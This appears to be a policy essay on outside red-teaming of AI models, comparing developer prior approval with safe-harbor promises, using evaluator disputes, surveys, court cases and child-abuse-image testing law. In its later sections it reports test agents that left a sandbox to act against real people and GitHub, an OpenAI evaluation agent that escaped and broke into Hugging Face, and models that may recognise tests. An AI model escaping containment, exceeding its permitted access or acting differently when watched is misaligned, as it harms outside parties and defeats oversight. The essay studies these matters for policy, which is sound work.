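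METR estimated in a related report that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow this progress, and METR stated that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were missing. Readers were better served by METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR could state that, apart from the redactions it noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

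Little of this applies to an outsider with an ordinary account. METR needed Anthropic's agreement because it wanted documents and data that only Anthropic had, whereas a graduate student who jailbreaks a chatbot at home needs only the chatbot. A company can require consent for work that depends on its internal information and still protect work like the student's, and nobody on the researchers' side seems to object to that.

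### Headlines, friendly testers and written evidence

Critics suspect that developers have more self-interested reasons. Longpre and colleagues, drawing on the history of social media, write that limiting researchers' access can reduce "dangerous headlines, public relations fallout, and lawsuits". No AI developer has given this as its reason, so it remains an inference.

There is better evidence that developers want a say over publication. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The stated concern was trade secrets, which is plausible because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to the risks of its models. But a reader who sees a redaction cannot tell whether the company was protecting a secret or its reputation. For flaws that outsiders find on their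 own, Anthropic says it coordinates the timing of disclosure to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others. The need for a fix might justify some delay, but a company might also seek delay because of a product launch.

Anthropic has since given up part of this control. METR may now publish without Anthropic's prior approval, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute in public. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the upper two have this right. Those in the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* noted that the announcement followed concerns among researchers about the laboratories' influence over independent reviews.

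The second suspicion is that developers who choose their testers will choose friendly ones. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression, from informal conversations among researchers, that knowing people at OpenAI helps an applicant get into its access programmes. This evidence is thin, and they attribute part of the problem to backlogs. A stronger concern is that testers who depend on a company for access or money have a reason to be polite, even if the company didn't choose them for that.

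Anthropic concedes that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet in September 2026 it announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

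Chosen testers are not always lenient, though. In May, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. But this is one example from a well-established evaluator with a reputation to protect, and an unknown researcher hoping for a second invitation might be more cautious about criticizing a developer.

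The third suspicion is that companies would rather not have flaws on record. A researcher's report is evidence that the company knew about a problem from a certain date, and lawyers for someone the flaw later injured could use it. No developer has said that this influences its rules, and critics have little direct evidence that it does. The closest evidence concerns copyright. Longpre and colleagues found that Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's access if the user relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation, and that Midjourney had changed its terms to threaten users with penalties in this area. These terms discourage people from collecting a particular kind of evidence, whatever the companies intended.

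However, the theory doesn't quite explain why a company would want to be asked first. Advance notice creates a record that the company received a description of the suspected flaw before the test began, and a refusal would look even worse in court than a report. A company that wanted to know nothing would do better to have no channel at all. Anthropic has also volunteered a good deal of awkward material. The misalignment section of its 186-page August report lists reasons why its conclusion might be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

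### What a promise gives up in advance

Legal caution is a more ordinary motive and doesn't require bad faith. A developer that publishes a safe harbor gives up legal claims before it knows who will run tests or what those tests will be. If it instead gives permission case by case, it sees the name and the plan first. It can limit the permission to one model for one month, add confidentiality terms, or turn down an applicant without explanation, and it keeps all its claims if it never answers a request.

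A developer that makes a conditional promise of protection gives up less than it sounds, because it can still act against anyone who breaks the conditions. It loses only its claims against people who followed its rules but still did something it disliked or had not foreseen. A company's lawyers find these cases the hardest to estimate, and some of them matter a lot. For example, OpenAI alleged in the New York Times copyright suit that the newspaper had hacked its product. If OpenAI had already promised to treat good-faith research on its models as authorised, it would first have had to show that the newspaper's conduct fell outside the promise.

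Changes in the technology add to the uncertainty. A lawyer who drafted a promise for chatbots in 2024 was probably thinking of offensive text. By 2026 the same words might cover a tester who sets an AI agent to work on live websites, where it could do what Claude Mythos 5 did during the British test. The company can change its rules for future tests but, under HackerOne's guidance, not for past ones. A company that promises to make a researcher's good faith known if someone else sues could also have to vouch for a tester against one of its own customers.

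Developers probably like clauses that reserve "sole discretion" over whether a tester acted in good faith because such clauses let them advertise a safe harbor while keeping nearly all the freedom of case-by-case permission. The developer decides after the test whether the promise applied. Developers have not given this explanation themselves.

Legally, a developer would do best if researchers notified it before testing and it promised nothing in return, because it would know who was testing what and could still sue them all. Approving tests in advance is less comfortable, because an approved tester may cause harm, and the victim may ask why the company agreed. Approval also requires staff to read the applications. Longpre and colleagues suspect that some researchers never hear back because developers have assigned too few people to the task. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI have each dropped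 some form of advance check on their customers. With thousands of people willing to test the leading models, a developer that reviewed every request would have to hire many more reviewers or leave most requests unanswered.

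## What asking first costs independent research

Ignoring an application has almost no consequences for the developer, but it can stop a study from starting. Asking first also gives the developer some say over who does the research and what they study, and lets it identify the researchers' accounts and treat them differently. Researchers who go ahead without asking avoid these problems but risk a ban or a lawsuit, and some abandon their research instead. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who want better protection, and much of it concerns social media rather than AI.

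### Waiting for an answer

The most useful figures on waiting times come from *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation that examined how six AI developers dealt with outside researchers and interviewed some of those researchers. Anthropic was reviewing applications for subsidised access about every four weeks, and OpenAI took four to six weeks. Applicants to these programmes wanted free or cheap use of a model as well as permission, so a review of permission alone might be quicker. However, the figures describe how often the companies reviewed applications, and some applicants may have waited much longer. Longpre and colleagues complain that some never heard back, but they don't say how many.

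Six weeks is a short time in academic research, but a chatbot can change several times in that period. *Testing the Black Box* (Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues, 2026) began as an attempt to measure whether chatbots give different health advice to different kinds of people, but it is mostly about the obstacles to measuring this. One obstacle was that developers change the model, its hidden instructions, its filters and its memory features without notice, and often without a version number researchers can cite. A researcher who notices a dangerous pattern in May and gets approval in July may therefore be testing a different product. If the pattern has gone, nobody will know how common it was or how many people it affected.

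These changes can be hard to spot from outside. Harrington and Vermeulen give the example of the image generators DALL-E, from OpenAI, and Gemini, from Google, whose filters added words to users' requests to make pictures of people more diverse. A researcher counting the faces in those pictures was measuring the filter as well as the model, and the company could change the filter overnight.

Constant changes to models also harm researchers who never ask permission, because their results go out of date and other people can't repeat their tests. Waiting for approval makes this worse but doesn't cause it. Developers could remove much of the problem by keeping old versions available, so that approved researchers could test the same model they had applied to test. Google did this in 2024, when it offered stable versions of Gemini and announced when it would withdraw each one. Gorijavolu and colleagues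 warn, however, that a version supplied to programmers may lack the memory, location data and safety filters that shape what a patient sees in the ordinary chatbot.

Some applicants with far more influence than a graduate student have also struggled to get access. In 2023 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta voluntarily agreed to let the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, test their models before release. Harrington and Vermeulen, citing press reports, say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta then released new models without giving it access. The companies wanted to know more about how the institute would run its tests and how long they would take. Google and Anthropic later allowed some tests. The institute had to ask, because it could not have tested an unreleased model without the developer's help, but its experience suggests that companies can be slow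 to grant access even when they have promised it.

A legal right to access doesn't always help either. Samuel (2025), in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*, describes a European research organisation that wanted to study how voters discussed political parties on X (formerly Twitter) during Germany's elections. It asked for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives qualified researchers a right to request it. X demanded more documents than the law requires, then refused without a clear explanation. This is the researchers' version of events. Their case also differs from red-teaming because they needed data that X held, whereas a red-teamer usually needs only a user account.

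All of this counts against prior approval but counts little against prior notification, since a researcher who only has to tell the developer can start the same day.

### Who gets chosen, and which questions get dropped

A developer that grants permission case by case may choose applicants much like its own staff, even though outsiders are useful partly because they know languages and places that the company doesn't. OpenAI acknowledged that the experts who tested GPT-4 before its release were mostly English-speaking academics from the United States, Canada and Britain. It has since recruited more widely.

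The developer also influences what gets studied. Harrington and Vermeulen found that applications typically ask for a research plan and a personal profile, and that the developers OpenAI and Cohere list the topics that interest them most. They worry that companies will favour research that fits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. They also looked at a US government pilot that passes donated computing resources on to researchers. OpenAI gave it $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic gave credits too, but researchers could not use them for work on model safety.

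A company that gives away credits can reasonably decide what they are for. Its list of eligible topics would matter much more if it also determined who could test at all, because nobody would have permission to study a subject the developer left out. Applicants often get no reasons for a refusal, so it would be hard to prove that a developer had refused a study because the results might embarrass it.

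Even researchers chosen by a developer may drop questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that outside assessors need a developer's goodwill to see its next model, so they may avoid findings that could jeopardise that goodwill. METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows that not all of them do.

Academics already publish a great deal of red-teaming research, but the number of papers may be a poor guide to how much research the present rules prevent. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) say that labs with direct connections to the AI companies do much of this work, and that thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to risk breaking a company's terms. They give no figures for either group, and all three organised the open letter of March 2024, but their argument is plausible.

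Researchers also drop questions without being told to. Longpre and colleagues report that many wait to see what others can do without being punished, then copy their methods. Some choose milder attacks over more offensive or dangerous ones, or test a model's text when testing its images or its use of other software might reveal more. An image generator that makes sexual pictures of real people could do more harm than a chatbot that swears when provoked, but testing the image generator is more likely to get a researcher banned.

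Quick approval or clear published permission would reduce the self-censorship that Longpre and colleagues describe, because it comes from uncertainty about the rules. A researcher with a letter from the developer allowing a study of abusive images would have much less to fear than one who guessed what the company would tolerate.

### Tests that work only if the company doesn't know

Some tests depend on the company not knowing who the tester is. In a paired test for housing discrimination, two people who are alike except for one trait, such as race, apply for the same home. If the landlord treats them differently, the trait is the most likely explanation. A landlord who knew which applicants were testers could treat them well, so the test would not work if the testers had to ask the landlord's permission first.

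Four American professors wanted to test websites for discrimination. Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios planned to use a program that would pose as many different visitors to property websites, each behaving in ways associated with a particular race, and then compare the homes each visitor was shown. Alan Mislove and Christopher Wilson planned to create fictitious job seekers and vacancies on hiring websites and see how the sites ranked the candidates. The fake vacancies would state that the job was not real, so that nobody would waste time applying.

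The hiring websites banned fake accounts, and some sites like those the professors wanted to study required advance permission for any research. The professors worried that breaking these rules was a federal crime under the CFAA, and in 2016 they and the publisher of the news site The Intercept sued the US attorney general. They argued, among other things, that a permission rule lets a website favour researchers whose views it likes. In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed most of their claims but let Wilson and Mislove continue with a free-speech claim.

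Two years later, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the same court decided the case without reaching the free-speech question. It held that the Act does not make it a crime merely to break a consumer website's terms of service, so the planned research was not criminal. The decision was a significant but limited win for covert testing. The law firm ZwillGen notes that it does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, and the litigation consultancy DisputeSoft notes that websites can still sue people who break their terms. The ruling also did not stop websites from closing testers' accounts. The court was deciding what the law punishes, so it did not rule on whether researchers should be able to test in secret.

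The same method applies to chatbots. In the self-harm study, a developer that knew which account was running the 300 conversations could put stricter filters on it or have staff watch it. A well-meaning developer could also distort the result by exempting the account from its filters so that the study could proceed. The researcher would then see answers that a real 13-year-old might never get.

The companies made an arrangement of this kind for the public red-teaming event at DEF CON in 2023. Harrington and Vermeulen report that the companies supplied connections designed so that inappropriate requests would not lead to bans. This was sensible for an event with thousands of participants, but it meant the event could not show how well the companies caught misuse of their ordinary products.

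Researchers would also find it hard to notice special treatment. Gorijavolu and colleagues tried to build simulated patients who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, but could not find out which signals the chatbots used. Location, cookies, past conversations and subscription type might all have affected the answers, and the researchers could not always reset a session to a clean state. If a developer treated a registered account more carefully than others, the difference might look like ordinary personalisation.

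The best-known case of a company supplying a special version of its AI model for a public comparison involves LMArena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised that one of them, Maverick, had come second on LMArena's leaderboard. Meta's announcement mentioned, though not prominently, that the ranked version was an "experimental" one it had tuned for conversation. The Maverick that the public could download behaved differently, and it came 32nd when LMArena later ranked it. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and changed its rules.

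People could compare the two versions fairly easily because anyone could download the one Meta released. If a chatbot runs only on the developer's computers, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether they were testing the version customers used. The case shows that a company can have both the means and a motive to offer its best version when it knows a test is taking place. It isn't evidence that a developer has given a known red-teamer a safer chatbot than everyone else, because Meta submitted the model itself and LMArena's votes measure what people like.

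The risk of distortion also depends on what the researcher is trying to find. Someone looking for a single wording that defeats a safeguard will usually either find it or not, and if the developer fixes the flaw first, the public still benefits. Distortion matters most for studies that measure how often something happens or compare how a system treats different people. Keeping these studies secret from the developer may not fully prevent distortion, because some models may behave differently when a conversation resembles an evaluation, a concern that Gorijavolu and colleagues note.

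Notifying the developer has the same drawback as asking for approval, because the developer learns about the test beforehand either way. A researcher who relies on protection afterwards can wait to reveal the account until the conversations are finished.

### Fear of bans and lawsuits

Asking first would probably not have helped Reid Southen, the artist Midjourney repeatedly suspended. Midjourney had no researcher access programme, according to Longpre and colleagues. In its terms from December 2023, it threatened users who knowingly infringed copyright in ways that cost it money: "We're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

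Southen still published his findings on copyrighted pictures, in a January 2024 article written with Gary Marcus for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, so the suspensions made the research more expensive but didn't suppress it. Longpre and colleagues write in their introduction that companies had suspended researchers with no opportunity to appeal, although their comparison of company policies lists Midjourney as having an appeals process.

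The other AI episode that researchers often mention is OpenAI's allegation, in a February 2024 court filing, that the New York Times had hacked its products. Axios' *OpenAI says NYT "hacked" ChatGPT to produce allegedly infringing results* (2024) reported OpenAI's claim that the Times had to exploit a bug and make tens of thousands of attempts. OpenAI also said that the newspaper had fed its own articles into the system. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) describes the Times' reply that it had only given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of its articles. In a brief quoted by TorrentFreak (2024), the newspaper called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false".

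The two sides may have been describing much the same thing. An ordinary way to test whether a model has memorised a text is to give it the start and see whether it supplies the rest, and tens of thousands of attempts would be normal for measuring a rare failure. The number of attempts matters for copyright because it helps show how often ordinary customers would see the copied text, but it doesn't make the testing hacking. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking laws.

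In a public filing, the developer called this sort of testing hacking. Researchers would be reluctant to ask before running a test like this one, because notice would let the company block the copying before anyone had recorded it.

The largest survey evidence of researchers giving up concerns studies of X. In November 2023 Dang, a Reuters reporter, described a survey of 167 academic and civil society researchers that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research ran at Reuters' request. The researchers reported 104 affected projects, of which 30 had been cancelled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to a different platform. Another 47 were continuing. The affected studies covered topics including hate speech and child safety.

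According to Dang, most respondents to this survey who had cancelled or paused their studies blamed changes to X's data service. X had ended free academic access to about 10 million posts a month, and its new prices ran from $100 to $42,000 a month. Separately, 104 of the 167 respondents said they were worried about legal action, but many of them may have been continuing with their work. Even so, people sometimes cite the survey as evidence that the threat of lawsuits stopped the research. Samuel, for example, writes that most of the researchers involved cited a fear of being sued.

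Their worry was reasonable, because X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in July 2023 after it published critical reports about the platform. A judge later dismissed the case, finding that X had sued "to punish CCDH for criticism, and perhaps to dissuade others". One anonymous researcher said in the survey that they had moved a study of how people discuss rape from X to another platform, partly because of the legal risk and partly because they doubted the validity of data collected without X's official service.

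The price of access, which most people blamed for cancelled studies of X, should be a smaller obstacle to a modest red-teaming study, because ordinary chatbot accounts are fairly cheap. The legal worry applies more directly to AI, since developers' terms also forbid much of the research. The coalition's 2025 survey, which Samuel describes, suggests that money is a bigger problem for technology researchers in general. Nearly nine in ten of the 91 respondents called funding their biggest challenge, and six in ten struggled to get the basic data they needed.

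*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 computer security researchers and 22 journalists between December 2025 and January 2026. About half had received a legal threat over their work. Most of those threats went no further than a letter, email or call, and only 8% of the people threatened reported a lawsuit. After a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. But 44% of all respondents, including some who had never received a threat, said that fear of threats had affected what they did. This figure covers threats from criminals as well as lawyers, so it overstates the effect of legal fear alone.

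Some people who had never been threatened thought they had avoided trouble by trying hard to reach the company before publishing. This supports contacting developers, though it concerns contact after a researcher has found the flaw.

People who gave up are hard to count in any survey. Doe and Whittaker advertised their survey on security websites and social media, and acknowledged that people who had been threatened were probably more likely to respond. Longpre and colleagues' sample was biased the opposite way because it left out people whom the rules had scared off, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

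People's stated fears may also differ from their behaviour. In the *Sandvig* case, the government pointed out that the professors had already done some of the research they said the law was discouraging, and had testified that they did not fear prosecution. Mislove also testified that the risk of exposing his students to prosecution weighed heavily on him. A professor with a permanent job may carry on while steering students towards safer subjects, and a count of cancelled projects would miss that.

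Permission doesn't entirely remove the fear of legal action. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators who work inside a developer by agreement also need legal protection, because a real or perceived legal risk can lead them to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions. For outside researchers, a consent rule makes testing safer if they get permission and riskier if they go ahead without it, since they can no longer say that they did not know the company objected.

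The evidence shows that fear of reprisal changes what some researchers do, but it is too weak to establish how much AI research has been lost. Longpre and colleagues report account bans at four developers but no lawsuit by an AI developer against an independent tester. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement of its usage policy as often lax.

### An invented example

A made-up example shows how these costs interact. Suppose that a study is worth 10,000 to the public and costs 3,000 to carry out. Without protection, the researcher faces a 2% chance of a legal dispute costing 400,000, an expected loss of 8,000. Protection after the fact reduces that chance to 0.2% and the expected loss to 800. Prior approval removes all the legal risk, but applying costs 500, the developer refuses half of all applications, and an answer takes three months. The study loses 10% of its remaining value each month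 because the system is changing.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 10,000 − 3,000 − 8,000 | −1,000 |
| Protection after the fact | 10,000 − 3,000 − 800 | 6,200 |
| Slow and uncertain approval | half of (7,290 − 3,000), minus 500 | 1,645 |
| Instant and certain approval | 10,000 − 3,000 − 500 | 6,500 |

After three months, 7,290 of the 10,000 remains, so an approved study produces 4,290. With an even chance of approval, the expected value is 2,145, or 1,645 after the cost of applying.

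In this example, even slow approval is better than no protection, because it makes the study worth doing. Protection after the fact is much better still, but instant and certain approval is best, since the researcher spends 500 to remove a remaining risk worth 800. A developer that wanted researchers to ask first could therefore do as well as a safe harbor if it quickly approved nearly everyone.

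To match protection after the fact, approval would need to arrive within about nine days if it were certain, or the developer would need to approve about 96% of applicants if approval were instant. Refusals do slightly more damage than delay here. The study is worth 3,000 with no delay but half the applications refused, and 3,790 with a three-month delay but no refusals.

The results depend heavily on the assumed 2% chance, and nobody knows the true figure. The unprotected study breaks even at 1.75%. At 1% it would be worth 3,000, so a researcher would do better to test without asking than to go through slow approval. The lack of known lawsuits against independent testers suggests that the true chance may be well below 2%, but a university's lawyers might act as though it were higher.

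The example also combines the researcher's gains and losses with the public's. In practice the public gets most of the benefit while the researcher faces the lawsuit. Someone who would gain only 3,500 from the study, perhaps through a publication or a better chance of a job, would decline it even with protection, because the work and the remaining risk come to 3,800. A grant covering the 3,000 cost of the work would do more to persuade this person than a stronger safe harbor.

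The calculation leaves out the cost of the developer's reviewers and any harm the test might do. It also leaves out distortion, which would change the result for some studies. Suppose a study compares how a chatbot treats users of different races, and loses half its value if the developer knows which accounts belong to the researcher. With instant and certain approval, the study would then be worth only 1,500, compared with 6,200 if the researcher could run it unannounced and defend it afterwards.

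## What protection after the fact does not cover

In the invented example, protection after the fact did well because it cut the chance of a legal dispute from 2% to 0.2%, which is a fair assumption only if the developer is the one party likely to object. Suppose a quarter of the original risk came from prosecutors or from other people the test affected. The developer's promise would not reduce that quarter, so the remaining chance would be 0.65%, and the study's expected value would fall from 6,200 to 4,400. The value of instant and certain approval would also fall, from 6,500 to 4,500, because a private letter from the developer binds outsiders no more than a published promise does.

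So some of the objections to the researchers' remedy also apply to the developers'. The rest apply only to protection after the fact, and most of those are about timing.

### People the promise does not bind

A company's promise does not bind third parties, as HackerOne warns in its model statement. This hardly matters for the self-harm study if the researcher uses the developer's own chatbot, but many people use chatbots built into another company's product. If the researcher ran the same 300 conversations on a homework app whose maker rents its model from a large developer, each company could waive only its own terms. The researcher would need promises from both, and might not know which developer supplies the model.

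A company that has adopted the statement will vouch for the researcher if an outsider sues, but a person harmed by a test has little reason to care that the developer approved of it.

### The wait for a ruling

A researcher who relies on protection afterwards carries the risk from the first prompt until somebody rules on their conduct. In American courts each side usually pays its own lawyers, so a researcher can be in the right and still end up with a large bill. If the company drops the case before a judge decides it, the researcher also has no ruling to show the next company. When a developer decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith, as Anthropic does, the wait may be shorter, but the decision is unlikely to be impartial.

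A ban can disrupt a study well before any lawsuit. Suppose a filter closes the researcher's account at conversation 40. Under the fairly generous appeal process that Longpre and colleagues sketched, a decision might take 30 days. If the developer updates the chatbot during that month, the researcher will have 40 conversations with one version and 260 left to run on another, and cannot honestly combine them into a single rate. The study has to start again, and the same filter may stop it at the same point. A law against suing good-faith researchers would not prevent this.

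The developers' side has the better argument here. The researcher could probably have finished the study if they had registered the account and staff had checked the register before suspending anyone. Registration might distort the results somewhat, but a researcher measuring how often a chatbot gives bad advice to supposed teenagers may well prefer a slightly distorted result to none.

### Conditions that are vague or can lapse

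Protection also depends on conditions that a researcher has to interpret before starting. HackerOne's statement covers tests "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The self-harm study seems to meet this condition because no child takes part, but the developer may believe a real child is in danger, and its staff might spend hours trying to identify that child or call the police. It is hard to say whether a researcher who never thought of this had designed the test to avoid harm, and a company annoyed by the results might judge differently from one that welcomed them.

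The protection can also lapse, because the researcher must report while the company's programme is active. If a researcher tested in March, the company closed the programme in April and the researcher reported in May, the wording taken literally would give no protection, even though the test was within the rules at the time. HackerOne's advice against removing protection retroactively might persuade a court, but the company's promise does not include it. Reporting early would be safer, but a researcher who reports after 40 conversations doesn't yet have a failure rate.

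Longpre and colleagues write that some researchers who are unsure what is acceptable share their findings only with a few close contacts. As a result, other people can't repeat the work, and the public hears about the flaw late. A safe harbor with unclear conditions may leave these researchers about as cautious as before. Clear written permission would help more, whether the company gave it to one person or to everybody.

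### Images that are a crime to make

A developer's consent cannot legalize a test that might produce sexual images of children, because making the image is itself a crime. American law generally treats such images as illegal even when AI generates them. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported that no federal protection existed for companies or researchers who wanted to test for this material. Some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their own laws, but testers there are still subject to stricter federal law. The developer's own staff face the same legal restrictions as outside testers.

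Testers therefore look for indirect evidence. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, suggests checking whether a model can produce lawful images of each element separately. If it can, Thorn assumes it could also combine them. Removing some kinds of picture from the training data may not be enough to prevent this. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani about preliminary results from a model whose training data her team had filtered, removing about 94% of the material for one concept, such as images of children. The model could still produce a picture that depended on that concept, a child wearing glasses. If filtering fails in this way, somebody needs to test the finished model.

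Even Thorn, an established organisation with an obvious reason to do this work, holds back on red-teaming. Its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners with authority to store and review abuse material, which slows their work. David Rust-Smith, one of the engineers, said they would do more red-teaming if they could tell which parts of it were legally risky. An unaffiliated researcher would presumably be more cautious still.

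The usual safe harbor promises are nearly useless when a developer finds child abuse material in a researcher's account. A company that adopts HackerOne's wording promises not to "report" a good-faith researcher, but it could hardly keep that promise, because American companies send reports of such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Since 2024, the law has also required them to preserve those reports for a year.

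Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, would prefer a narrow statute that lets companies test without fear of prosecution. She has also proposed that the Justice Department publish a letter promising restraint, as it did for security research in 2022, or that the president issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either one. Another of her options is for the department to make private agreements with individual companies, which she thinks would not work at scale. In January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of people without their consent, she made her case in the New York Times. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her complaint that the law does not "correctly distinguish" well-meaning testers from malicious users. She called for immediate congressional hearings, according to Stanford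 HAI's page on her work, *Riana Pfefferkorn*. She had earlier told Mithani that some people in Congress saw legal protection for testing as a favour to big technology companies that deserved punishment.

People who want the images could pose as safety testers. Pfefferkorn suggests addressing this by giving immunity only to a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but also every independent researcher. Since the company would decide whom to hire, even a leading advocate of a safe harbor in this area has suggested something close to prior approval.

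Britain has chosen state approval. David Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they tried to test what their models could produce. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to make regulations giving a defence to people they have authorised to test whether a technology can create prohibited material. The defence applies to many offences, including those on child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images shared without consent. It also covers some written material, such as advice on how to groom a child, which matters for testing chatbots.

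Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. They may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that Parliament must approve the regulations but will not vote on who gets authorised. It describes authorisation as "essentially a contractual or regulatory process".

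The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and the power to make the regulations took effect on 29 June. A tester has no defence until ministers use that power, and there was no sign by early December that they had. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet from May, confirms that creating or possessing the images with AI remains illegal in the meantime.

Few people are likely to qualify when the scheme starts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is helping the Home Office consult on the conditions. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the government will authorise "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds abuse images online, as an example. A graduate student working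 alone has almost no chance of being authorised. Even an authorised charity may need the developer's cooperation, because the defence applies to criminal offences and does not waive a company's terms of service or require the company to give the charity an account.

Only the state can make such a test lawful, so telling the developer first, or getting its approval or its promise not to sue, would not be enough. The state could in principle judge testers afterwards. For example, a separate offence in the same Act, not yet in force, will forbid people to make or possess AI tools built to generate child abuse images. People working to prevent or investigate crime will have a defence, but they will have to prove it after being charged. A charity's trustees would be unlikely to let staff work on those terms.

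State approval in advance therefore looks like the right rule for deliberate tests. The argument resembles the one about weapons information but is stronger, because a successful test itself creates illegal material, and an impostor would already have it before any court heard the case. The drawback is that a handful of approved organisations will have to check a very large number of models. Approval also can't help someone who unintentionally receives an illegal image while testing an image generator for another purpose. That person had no reason to ask first and would depend on prosecutors' judgement.

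### A test that reached other people's systems

AISI had all the permission a developer can give when its July 2026 hacking test reached the real internet from a simulated network. Anthropic and OpenAI treat it as a trusted partner, so it could switch off their filters.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent (an AI model that carries out a long task by itself) acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. The maintainer of the software project that Mythos 5 targeted refused its malicious code, but in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert.

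AISI had consent from the companies that made the models, but those at risk were the maintainer, others whom the agent contacted, and GitHub, which hosts the project. Whether Anthropic had approved the test made no difference to them. Nobody had asked them, and AISI could not have asked in advance because it did not expect the agent to approach them. GitHub later confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service.

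The causes lay mostly in AISI's design. It had left internet access open so that agents could download tools, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Errors in some task instructions made the tasks appear impossible to solve within the rules, although the agent also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. Nobody was watching the runs live. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. The team then stopped everything within about an hour.

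Prior approval might have changed the outcome if a developer reviewing the plan had asked what would happen if the agent left the simulated network, but the developers' record that month gives little reason to expect it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner led to the earlier break-ins by Claude models. OpenAI had a worse failure with nobody else involved. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that an agent in one of OpenAI's own evaluations escaped its closed environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later. A rule that testers ask the developer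 first would have made no difference, because OpenAI needed nobody's approval to test its own models.

Prior notice would not have prevented AISI's incident either, since Anthropic already knew about the work. Notice afterwards helped. AISI told GitHub before publishing its account, worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users the agent had dealt with, and contacted other affected parties. It also planned an independent review by METR.

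Protection after the fact would have done very little. A developer's safe harbor covers only the developer's own systems, so it could not have stopped GitHub or the maintainer from complaining. If an independent researcher had run a similar exercise with an ordinary account, the filters would have been on, making the same behaviour less likely. But if an agent had still targeted a real project, the researcher would have had to deal with its owners alone.

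Such a researcher might also struggle to show good faith. Most definitions depend on whether the tester designed the work to avoid harm. Here that comes down to the network settings, since the tester did not choose what the agent did. In July, AISI could fairly say that it had not seen a model behave like this before. Now that its account is public, a tester who leaves internet access open in a similar exercise has a much weaker excuse, so the same definitions are harder to meet.

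AISI has since decided to restrict its agents' network access, monitor runs as they happen, and check that each task can be solved in the intended way. These precautions would have protected the maintainer far better than any permission, and either an approval or a safe harbor could require them.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business software

The dispute between Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral concerns an ordinary break-in at an AI company rather than a test of its chatbot. It is still a good case for examining protection after the fact, because Anthropic had already invited outsiders to look for flaws and published the rules.

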